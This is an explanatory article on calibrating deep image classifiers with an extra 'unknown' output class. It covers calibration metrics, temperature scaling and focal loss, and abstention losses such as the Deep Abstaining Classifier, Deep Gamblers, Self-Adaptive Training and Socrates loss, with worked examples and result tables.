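# Calibrating deep classifiers by training them with an extra "unknown" class

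## What is a calibrated classifier, and why give it an "unknown" class?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, its known classes. Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which report a probability, called the confidence, with each prediction. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. This matters when people use the confidence to make decisions. A clinic may accept a network's diagnosis when the confidence is high and send the scan to a physician when it is low, so the physician would never see a scan that the network misdiagnosed with 99% confidence.

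Neural networks are still frequently miscalibrated, according to *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026), which divides the remedies into two families. Post-hoc methods correct a trained network's probabilities without changing the network, typically using a separate set of labelled images. Train-time methods change the training, but they add loss terms or settings that someone has to choose. One train-time approach gives a network with K known classes an extra output, the unknown class, and uses a loss function that determines when probability should move to it.

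### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and fox, and the classifier outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat", with confidence 0.67.

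During training, a loss function scores these probabilities against the correct label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The standard loss function is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true class probabilities. Suppose 70% of a batch of blurry photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. A model that reports 0.7 for "cat" on all of them has an average loss of 0.61, while one that reports 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. A network trained with cross-entropy would therefore be calibrated if it reached the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out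 in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Real training doesn't reach that minimum and uses limited data, so the network can still be miscalibrated.

### How to measure calibration

The usual formal definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), which drew wide attention to miscalibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct with probability p. Researchers can't check this for every p with a finite test set, so they group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy.

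A reliability diagram plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With n test images in total and n_b of them in bin b,

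ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy of bin b − mean confidence of bin b|,

where the sum runs over all bins. Here is the calculation for 100 images and five bins of equal width, the lowest two of them empty:

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
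| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The last column adds up to 0.080, an ECE of 8 percentage points. If all 100 images go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE falls to 6 points. The underconfidence in the lowest occupied bin now cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere, though the classifier is the same. Too many bins can inflate the ECE, because a bin with few images has a noisy accuracy and the noise counts as error. Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins could determine whether the more accurate networks in one family looked better or worse calibrated than the others. Small differences in ECE between two papers deserve little weight unless both use the same binning.

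Most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top bins, which then dominate the ECE, so adaptive ECE (AdaECE) sets the bin edges to put equally many images in each bin. Classwise ECE computes the calibration error of every class's probability, not just the predicted class's, and averages over the classes. On a task with 100 classes, most of those probabilities are close to zero, so classwise values are much lower than ordinary ECE values and the two are not comparable. An even stricter standard requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics and notes that calibration of the top class alone is the most common form.

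### Overconfidence, and sometimes the reverse

Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network, the five-layer LeNet, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.53 points.

Their explanation starts from what happens once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. In the earlier example of the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the top class is already right, but doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Tripling them cuts it to 0.05. The loss falls even though the network has learned nothing new about cats, and because it never reaches zero at finite logits, scaling them up further always lowers it. If a test image has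 the same original logits but shows a dog, doubling them raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100. Late in training, the average cross-entropy on test images began to rise. Misclassified images accounted for all of the increase, because the network was growing steadily more confident in its wrong answers. Accuracy can improve even as cross-entropy gets worse. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test cross-entropy rose, which helps explain why people who tuned for accuracy did not notice the problem.

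Overfitting of this sort is probably not the whole cause. Guo and colleagues said they had not proved causation, and Lane cites a theoretical result that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

Overconfidence is not universal either. Minderer and colleagues examined 180 image models and found that the best recent ones were well calibrated, most of them only slightly overconfident. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident, probably because it was the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability from the correct class to all the others. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later tested six architectures on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, and found that the three newest (ConvNeXt,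 EVA and BEiT) were all underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 3.8.

Six architectures are a small sample, but they are enough to show that not every network needs its confidence lowered. Any probability a network assigns to the unknown class comes out of the known classes, which improves calibration if the network is overconfident but worsens it if the network is underconfident, unless something compensates.

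### Temperature scaling and focal loss

Temperature scaling is one of two established techniques used for comparison below. It is a post-hoc method that divides all the logits of a trained network by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the confidence for the cat photograph drops from 0.67 to 0.51, while a T below 1 raises confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. The practitioner picks the T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out images. One likely reason this loss can repair the miscalibration it produced, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), is that a single parameter, unlike a huge network, has little room to overfit. On Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.26 points.

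During training, focal loss multiplies each image's cross-entropy by the focal term (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ (gamma) is a setting, often 2. With γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the term is 0.01, so an image the network already classifies well contributes only a hundredth of its cross-entropy to the loss, and training mostly stops inflating the logits for that image.

The drawback is that focal loss is not proper. Suppose a type of image has two possible labels, one of which is correct 80% of the time. With γ = 2, the expected focal loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of about 0.63 rather than 0.8. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss is not proper in general, but add that its minimum is correct when the target puts all its probability on one class, as ordinary labels do. Even so, focal loss counteracts overconfidence largely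 by favouring less extreme probabilities, and this can make the model underconfident.

### What an extra output changes

The argument for an unknown class starts from a limitation of the softmax. Its K probabilities must sum to one for any image, and they depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the classifier assigns a photograph of a teapot the logits −5, −6 and −7 for cat, dog and fox, which is strong evidence against all three. The probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as for the cat. If we add a fourth output for the unknown class, and its logit is 0 for both pictures, that class receives 0.08 of the probability for the cat and 0.99 for the teapot.

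Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, call this the "closed-world nature" of softmax and blame it for overconfidence generally. Their case is good for pictures like the teapot but weaker for ordinary test images, which do belong to one of the known classes. A K-way softmax can represent uncertainty between cat and dog by giving each a probability of one half, and temperature scaling calibrates many networks without any extra output. Since K outputs are already enough to represent the right probabilities, if an unknown class improves calibration on known classes, it must do so through its effect on training.

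Training is also the difficult part, because an ordinary dataset contains no images labelled "unknown". Under plain cross-entropy, any probability given to the extra output is taken from the correct class, so training would drive it towards zero. Some other training signal has to raise that probability, and researchers have drawn on three sources for it.

One way to train the unknown class is to use the model's own errors. When the network does badly on a training image, it can lower its loss by assigning probability to the unknown class, so it learns to use that class from hard or mislabelled examples. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, building on earlier losses that taught networks to abstain.

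Another is real outlier images, which are photographs from outside the known classes, usually from another dataset. They are labelled "unknown" and added to the training data. They give a direct signal, but someone must find suitable images, and these can represent only a small part of everything that is not a cat, dog or fox.

The third source is outliers generated by an algorithm, so nobody has to collect them. Wang and colleagues generate points in the network's internal feature space instead of whole pictures, which saves a good deal of computation.

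### Three different goals

An "unknown" output trained on misclassified images of cats measures something different from one trained on images of teapots. Papers on the subject tend to conflate three goals that need separate tests.

Calibrated confidence, as defined above, means that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Abstaining on likely errors, or selective classification, means answering only when some score is high enough and handing the rest to a person. The score must rank right answers above wrong ones, but its numerical value doesn't matter. Spotting outliers means recognising inputs that belong to no known class, for which every possible answer is wrong.

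Doing well at one of these does not guarantee doing well at the others. Lane gives the example of a classifier for two equally common classes that always reports 50% confidence. It is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Halving every confidence a good classifier reports would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Methods that improve calibration can also make it harder to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) shows that an earlier calibration technique narrowed the gap in confidence between the two on a version of CIFAR-100 with very uneven class sizes. ECE is usually computed only on test images of the known classes, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles outliers such as teapots.

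Accuracy can matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from the same family in a setting where abstaining carries a fixed penalty and a mistake carries a larger one. The larger network had a classification error 8 points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher. It incurred a lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

The two unknown-class papers introduced so far are both framed as work on calibration, but Wang and colleagues designed their extra output to rise as an input becomes less like the training data, which is closer to outlier detection. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on known classes and left selective classification and outlier detection to future work.

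## How can a network learn to say "unknown" from its own mistakes?

The unknown class in Socrates loss comes from older work on other problems. In 2019 and 2020, three research groups published losses for training networks with an extra output. These losses need only ordinary labelled images, without outliers. Two of the groups wanted networks that could decline to answer, and the third wanted to train on data with many wrong labels.

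All three losses penalize the network less for putting probability on the unknown class than for putting it on a wrong class. Here p_y is the probability of the class named by the training label, and p_u is the probability of the unknown class. Plain cross-entropy, −log p_y, is equally high whether the remaining probability is on a wrong class or on the unknown class. If moving probability to the unknown class carried no penalty, the network would answer "unknown" to everything, so each loss must also discourage overusing that class.

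A network might give a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for fox and 0.2 for unknown. The network is more or less right if the training label is "cat", but if the label is "fox", either the network or the label is wrong.

### The Deep Abstaining Classifier

Large networks can memorise even random labels, and they then do worse on new images. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, tried to prevent this with a network they named the Deep Abstaining Classifier, or DAC. Its loss is

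L = (1 − p_u) × [−log( p_y / (1 − p_u) )] + α log( 1 / (1 − p_u) )

The fraction p_y / (1 − p_u) is the renormalised probability of the labelled class, calculated by removing the unknown class and rescaling the others to sum to one. In the example, "cat" has a renormalised probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The first term is thus the usual cross-entropy over the known classes, weighted by 1 − p_u, so an image counts for less as p_u rises. The second term, scaled by the setting α (alpha), penalises abstaining. It is zero when p_u is zero and grows without limit as p_u approaches one.

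The derivative of the loss shows that training raises an image's unknown logit if the first term is larger than α and lowers it if the first term is smaller. For the photograph above, the first term is 0.38 with the label "cat" and 1.66 with the label "fox". With α = 1, p_u falls for "cat" and rises for "fox". With α = 0.1 it would rise for both labels, and with α = 3 it would fall for both.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also proved that a training step never lowers the logit of the labelled class, however high p_u is. The network keeps learning from images it abstains on and can stop abstaining on them later.

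If α stays fixed, long training ends with the network abstaining on every image or on none. When α is too small, p_u goes to one on every image, the gradients vanish and learning stops. Otherwise the labelled class keeps gaining probability until the first term falls below α even for the mislabelled images, and p_u returns to zero.

The remedy is to change α during training. The network first trains without abstaining for a number of warm-up epochs (passes through the training data), 20 in several of the experiments, while the algorithm keeps a running average of the first term. The algorithm then sets α to a small fraction of that average, 1/64 in those experiments, and raises it in equal steps, once per epoch, to a chosen final value. While α is small, the network abstains on all but the easiest images, and it classifies more images as α rises. Memorisation can still set in late in a long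 run, when the training steps have become very small, so the practitioner has to use validation images to pick a good epoch.

Thulasidasan and colleagues first tested the method on wrong labels that coincided with a visible feature. They added a smudge to 10% of the images in STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs, and randomised the labels of the smudged images. The DAC's abstention rate on the training images settled at about 10%. On the test set, the DAC abstained on most of the smudged photographs and very few others.

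A harder test randomised the training labels of all the monkeys. The DAC then abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network trained on the same data classified about 20% of them correctly and gave many of its wrong answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. The DAC had in effect learned to use its unknown class for monkeys rather than for uncertainty in general.

A third test blurred 20% of the images and randomised their labels. The DAC was right on about 79% of the images it answered, while an ordinary network was right on 63% of all images. Most of that gap comes from the DAC not answering some images, because the ordinary network did no better than chance on the blurred images and so must have been right on about 76% of the sharp ones.

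When wrong labels follow no visible pattern, Thulasidasan and colleagues used the DAC as a filter. They trained it on the noisy data and chose the epoch at which its renormalised predictions did best on validation images with clean labels. They then removed the training images that those predictions got wrong and trained an ordinary network on the rest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a 34-layer ResNet. The "perfect filter" removes exactly the corrupted labels.

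| Data and training set | 20% of labels randomised | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 88.9 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DAC filter | 92.9 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, perfect filter | 92.6 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 69.2 | 62.9 | 55.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DAC filter | 73.6 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, perfect filter | 77.2 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 58.5 |

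On CIFAR-10 the filter adds 4 to 8 points and comes close to the perfect filter at moderate noise. It helps less on CIFAR-100, where at the highest noise level it discarded 87% of the training images, and a third of the labels it kept were still wrong. The networks in this table are ordinary K-way classifiers, because the unknown class was used only to filter the data before they were trained.

### Deep Gamblers

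*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes its loss for selective classification from the mathematics of betting. In a race with K horses, a gambler divides all their money between the horses and a reserve. Each dollar on the winner pays back o dollars, each dollar on a loser is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The network's K + 1 probabilities are the shares of the money, and the labelled class is the winner. One dollar therefore becomes o × p_y + p_u dollars, where p_y is the probability of the labelled class and p_u is the probability of "unknown", which corresponds to the reserve.

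Over many races these factors multiply. A gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore maximise the average of their logarithm. Dividing the factor by o shifts the logarithm by a constant and leaves the best strategy unchanged, which gives the loss

L = −log( p_y + p_u / o )

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than keeping the money in reserve, so the gambler should never bet. If o is above K, the gambler can make a certain profit by spreading the money evenly over all K horses, and should keep nothing in reserve.

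This loss limits p_u without a separate penalty, by counting probability on the unknown class only 1/o as much as probability on the right class. Its derivative shows that training raises the unknown logit when the renormalised probability of the labelled class is below 1/o and lowers it when that probability is above 1/o. With o = 2, the threshold is 0.5. The photograph's renormalised probabilities are 0.625 for "cat" and 0.125 for "fox", so p_u falls if the label is "cat" and rises if it is "fox".

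The same rule helps explain why Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks ended up abstaining on every image when o was below 6.3. An untrained network with ten classes gives each of them about the same probability, roughly 0.1 after renormalisation, which is below 1/o for every permitted payoff. Training on nearly any image then moves probability towards the unknown class.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with plain cross-entropy and switching to the new loss later. The first stage lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On these two datasets, they needed it only for payoffs below about 6. On Cats vs. Dogs, which has two classes, they used a 50-epoch first stage for every payoff.

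Low payoffs gave the best results. Liu and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.2 and chose among them using validation images. The best single networks had o = 2.2 on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on SVHN and 2.0 on Cats vs. Dogs. Cats vs. Dogs has two classes, so it corresponds to a race with two horses. At a payoff of 2, keeping money in reserve does no better than splitting it evenly between the horses, so the theory gives no reason to use the unknown class. The loss still did well there, which suggests that its benefit comes partly from how it changes training.

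Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, criticize the payoff for needing careful tuning on validation data and for being the same for every image, although some are harder than others. They describe a later variant that blends pairs of images during training and sets the payoff by how evenly the two images are blended.

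Once the network is trained, Liu and colleagues withhold an answer when p_u exceeds a threshold chosen to give the coverage they want. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a different rule, which needs no threshold. The network answers if o times the highest known-class probability is greater than p_u. It would answer for the photograph, since 2 × 0.5 = 1 is greater than 0.2.

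In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues rotated a handwritten 9 in steps until it was upside down. The network classified it first as a 9, then as a 5, and finally as a 6, and p_u peaked at each change, as it should.

### Self-Adaptive Training

In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) corrupted the labels of 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a network on it. Partway through training, the network predicted the true labels of about 80% of the training images, although only 60% of the labels were clean. Because the predictions were more accurate than the labels, Huang and colleagues started mixing the predictions into the labels.

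Their basic method, which has no unknown class, gradually replaces each image's label with a running average of the network's predictions for that image. It gives less weight to images whose average doesn't clearly favor one class. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, the method reached 92.6% accuracy in a single training run, compared with 90.7% for the DAC filter, which needs two runs.

For selective classification they added an unknown class, citing both the DAC and Deep Gamblers as inspiration, and used the loss

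L = −[ t log p_y + (1 − t) log p_u ]

Here t is an adaptive target between 0 and 1, stored separately for every training image. It starts at 1 and moves a little towards the network's current prediction each epoch:

new t = 0.99 × old t + 0.01 × p_y

This loss is cross-entropy with the label split between the labelled class, which gets a share t, and the unknown class, which gets 1 − t. Training raises p_u when it is below 1 − t and lowers it when it is above. Huang and colleagues stress that this gives the network an explicit signal for when to abstain, which the two earlier losses lack.

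The slow average keeps the target from falling quickly. If the probability of an image's labelled class stayed at 0.1, the target would still be 0.43 after 100 epochs and would reach 0.14 at the end of the 300-epoch run. If it stayed at 0.9, the target would never fall below 0.9. In practice the probability changes too, because training pulls p_y towards t while t drifts towards p_y.

Because every target starts at 1, the loss begins as plain cross-entropy and changes by itself, so this version needs no warm-up, abstention penalty or payoff. The result depends on how fast the average moves. Once p_y and t agree on an image, neither is pushed to change, whatever their shared value, so the outcome depends on the path that training took. Huang and colleagues call their method insensitive to its settings, but in their label-noise tests, changing the factor in the average from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered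 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 84.4%. They did not report the same check for the version with an unknown class.

### The same photograph under each loss

The table applies the losses to the photograph with probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for fox and 0.2 for unknown. The values for Self-Adaptive Training assume that the network's past predictions mostly matched the label "cat" (t = 0.9) or mostly differed from the label "fox" (t = 0.3). The last column gives the size of the gradient on the fox logit, which measures how strongly one training step pushes the network towards predicting "fox".

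| Loss | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "fox" | Push towards "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Deep Abstaining Classifier, α = 1 | 0.60 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| Deep Gamblers, o = 2 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 0.40 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.78 | 1.82 | 0.20 |

The loss values depend on the settings, so they are of little use for ranking the methods. The last column is more informative. Under each of the three losses, the network learns less from a label that contradicts its prediction than it would under plain cross-entropy. This helps when the label is wrong, but it slows learning when the photograph really does show an unusual fox. Focal loss has the opposite effect and lets the hard images dominate training.

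### Results in selective classification

Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues ran their main comparisons on the same datasets with the same kind of network, a 16-layer VGG. Their baseline, softmax response, is an ordinary classifier that withholds its least confident answers. They also compared against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides whether to answer. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent of the images answered:

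| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. At 90% coverage, softmax response therefore makes about 260 mistakes, Deep Gamblers 197 and Self-Adaptive Training 174. At 70% coverage, the counts are 29, 30 and 24. These differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

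Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy, because the two newer networks make fewer mistakes even when they answer everything. The ranking of answers also seems to improve, at least at moderate coverage. Going from 100% to 80% coverage divides the error rate by about nine for both newer networks and by about six for softmax response.

Self-Adaptive Training had the lowest error rate on Cats vs. Dogs at low coverage. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.15%, compared with 0.46% for Deep Gamblers and 0.68% for softmax response. Those rates correspond to about 6, 18 and 27 mistakes per 4,000 answered images.

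It is less clear whether the unknown output itself causes the improvement. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues ignored p_u in a network trained with their loss and rejected its least confident answers instead. This rejected almost the same images as using p_u had. They concluded that the loss had produced better internal features, a possibility that later studies of abstention scores explored further.

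### Later uses outside image classification

Climate scientists have a natural use for abstention, because some states of the ocean make the weather easier to predict than others. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, modified the DAC for this purpose. Their NotWrong loss is

L = −log( p_y + p_u ) − α log( 1 − p_u )

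The sum p_y + p_u is the probability of not being wrong, which gives the loss its name. The first term equals the Deep Gamblers loss with a payoff of 1, at which betting returns no more than the reserve, and the second term is the DAC's penalty for abstaining. A feedback controller adjusts α throughout training so that the network abstains on a preset share of the data.

Barnes and Barnes tested the method on synthetic maps of sea-surface temperature, which the network had to sort into ten classes. In one test, the labels were fully reliable only for the 29% of maps in which part of the equatorial Pacific was warm, as in an El Niño, and half of the other labels were randomised. They compared the method with ordinary networks that withheld their least confident answers.

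Across three such tests, the abstaining networks were up to 4.5 points more accurate than the best ordinary network at the same coverage. This was the largest gain in an experiment with 50 training runs per setting, so a typical gain would be smaller. In the El Niño test, both kinds of network picked out similar shares of the reliable maps, but the abstaining ones classified those maps better, which again suggests an effect on training. Barnes and Barnes also found that their loss did better than the original DAC loss on these tasks.

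Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, applied the DAC to cancer registry work, training it on 1.04 million pathology reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. The registries require 97% accuracy, so the training procedure tunes α until accuracy on the answered reports reaches that level. For histology (the type of tumour tissue), which has 599 classes, a network without abstention was right 78.6% of the time. The DAC reached 97.5% on the reports it answered, but it abstained on 78.5% of all reports.

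The network abstained most on rare and overlapping classes. It never correctly assigned "non-small cell carcinoma", a category that includes two of the other common lung diagnoses. Registrars also consult other documents, so some of these reports lack the information needed to settle the diagnosis, and abstaining is the right response to them.

Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, used abstention to handle noisy labels when training networks to outline organs and instruments in surgical images. The DAC's penalty always pulls p_u towards zero, which eventually forces the network to fit bad labels. Their penalty instead pulls p_u towards an estimate of the share of wrong labels. On cataract surgery images with 25% label noise, their best version beat its counterpart without abstention by 5.35 points on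 a standard measure of overlap with the true outlines.

### Calibration was not the aim

None of the three original papers reports an ECE or a reliability diagram. Two of them use the word "calibrate" in other senses. Liu and colleagues calibrate a rejection threshold, and Huang and colleagues calibrate the training process. Selective classification needs only a good ranking of predictions by confidence, so Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training could have achieved their results even if their probabilities were badly wrong.

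Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say these two methods are underexplored for calibration, and they later measured their calibration in a comparison of their own. While analysing Self-Adaptive Training, they noticed that its calibration was correlated with the average probability it gave the unknown class. They cautioned that this does not establish a cause, but it led them to ask whether a loss could use the unknown class for calibration directly.

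## How does Socrates loss use the unknown class to calibrate?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues saw the correlation in a 16-layer VGG and a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with Self-Adaptive Training. They held the adaptive target at 1 for the first 200 epochs with the VGG and the first 150 with the ResNet, so both networks began with plain cross-entropy. Once the target could change, the average probability of the unknown class rose and the ECE jumped with it.

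Their tentative explanation is that the probabilities of the correct classes went wrong at that point. The curves can't establish the cause, because at the switch the labelled class's target began to fall and the unknown class began to receive probability. Either change could have raised the ECE.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues designed a loss that regulates the unknown class and stays the same throughout training. They had found that methods which switch losses partway through tend to be accurate but unstable, while methods with a single loss are stable but less accurate, and they wanted both accuracy and stability. They named their loss Socrates loss, after the saying "I know that I know nothing".

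### The formula

For one training image, the loss is

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ × [ t log p_y + β (1 − t) log p_u ]

where p_y is the probability of the labelled class and p_u is the probability of the unknown class. With γ = 0 and β = 1, this is the loss that Huang and colleagues used for selective classification. Socrates loss adds the focal term in front and the factor β inside.

The focal term multiplies everything in the brackets, so it also shrinks the unknown term on images the network already classifies with high confidence.

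The adaptive target t again starts at 1 and is the same running average as in Self-Adaptive Training, with a momentum α in place of 0.99:

new t = α × old t + (1 − α) × p_y

The momentum α, which is unrelated to the abstention penalty α in the DAC, sets how slowly t changes. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used α = 0.999 in four of their seven experiments, which makes t change very slowly. Even if the labelled class had zero probability throughout a 300-epoch run, t would end at 0.74, so the weight 1 − t on the unknown class can reach at most 0.26.

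The last ingredient is β, which they call the dynamic uncertainty penalty:

β = (largest probability outside the labelled class) − p_u

β is the largest probability among all classes except the labelled one, including the unknown class, minus p_u. If the largest is 0.3, for a wrong known class, and the unknown class has 0.2, β is 0.1. If the unknown class has the largest, β is p_u − p_u = 0. The second term in the brackets then disappears, leaving a focal loss weighted by t.

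Socrates loss is meant to make "unknown" the second most probable class when the network is right and the most probable class when it is wrong.

The search has to exclude the labelled class. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the unknown class 0.08. If the search included the labelled class, β would be 0.82, and the loss would reward the network for moving probability from the correct class to the unknown class.

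Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues describe β as a penalty for failing to recognise uncertainty. That fits a comparison with focal loss, which never rewards the unknown class at all. Compared with Self-Adaptive Training, though, β is a brake. Leave out the focal term and suppose that only the labelled and unknown classes have any probability. For fixed t and β, the bracketed terms then balance at

p_u = β (1 − t) / [ t + β (1 − t) ]

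With t = 0.7, Self-Adaptive Training (β = 1) pulls p_u towards 0.30, while a β of 0.1 pulls it towards 0.04. The pull stops once p_u exceeds the probability of the likeliest wrong class. Limiting p_u in this way is sensible because the work began with the observation that calibration got worse as the unknown class grew.

### One training step

The algorithm processes the training images in small batches, usually of 128. For each batch it does the following:

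1. In the first epoch, it sets t to 1 for every image.
2. The network computes K + 1 probabilities per image.
3. The algorithm finds the largest probability outside the labelled class and subtracts p_u to get β.
4. It updates t with the new value of p_y.
5. It computes the loss for each image and averages over the batch.
6. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce that average.

The algorithm needs to store only t between epochs, which is one number per training image. It recomputes β each time. The user chooses γ and α but not β.

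In the paper's equation, t stays at 1 for the whole first epoch, whereas the pseudocode starts updating it during that epoch. With α = 0.999, the two values of t differ by at most 0.001 then.

The pseudocode does not show whether the optimiser treats β as a fixed number or also differentiates through it. If the gradient passes through β, the network can lower the loss directly by moving probability from the strongest wrong class to "unknown".

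### A cat, a pink cat and a pink cat toy

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate the loss with a classifier that has two known classes, "predator" and "non-predator". All three images carry the label "predator", and the settings are γ = 2 and α = 0.9. These are the values at epoch 31:

| Image | Predator | Non-predator | Unknown | t | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 |
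| Pink cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Pink cat toy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 |

For the cat, the network has been confident before, so t is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. "Unknown" is the strongest alternative, so β is zero. The loss is 0.1² × 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.0009.

The toy's loss is about 90 times the cat's. Most of the difference comes from the focal term, which is 0.25 for the toy and 0.01 for the cat, a factor of 25. The remaining factor of about 3.7 comes from the logarithm of p_y and its weight t.

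The pink cat and the toy have the same p_y and the same t, so only the unknown term separates them. For the toy, "unknown" is more probable than "non-predator", so β is zero. For the pink cat, "non-predator" is more probable, and the term adds 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.02 to the loss. If the search for the largest probability included the labelled class, the losses would be 0.147 for the pink cat and 0.117 for the toy, so the term would penalize the toy even though its probabilities are in the intended order.

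The adaptive target t also halves the toy example's loss, which would be 0.173 with t = 1. The focal term gives more weight to images that are hard for the network, but t reduces the weight of those that have been hard for a long time.

To see which way the probabilities will move, we need the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, not just these loss values. For the pink cat, with t and β treated as fixed during the step, the "unknown" logit falls even though β is positive, because the pull towards "predator" is stronger. Its derivative is 0.058, compared with 0.060 without the unknown term. The "non-predator" logit falls faster, with a derivative of 0.105, so "unknown" gains on "non-predator", but mainly because training pushes harder against the more probable of the two wrong answers.

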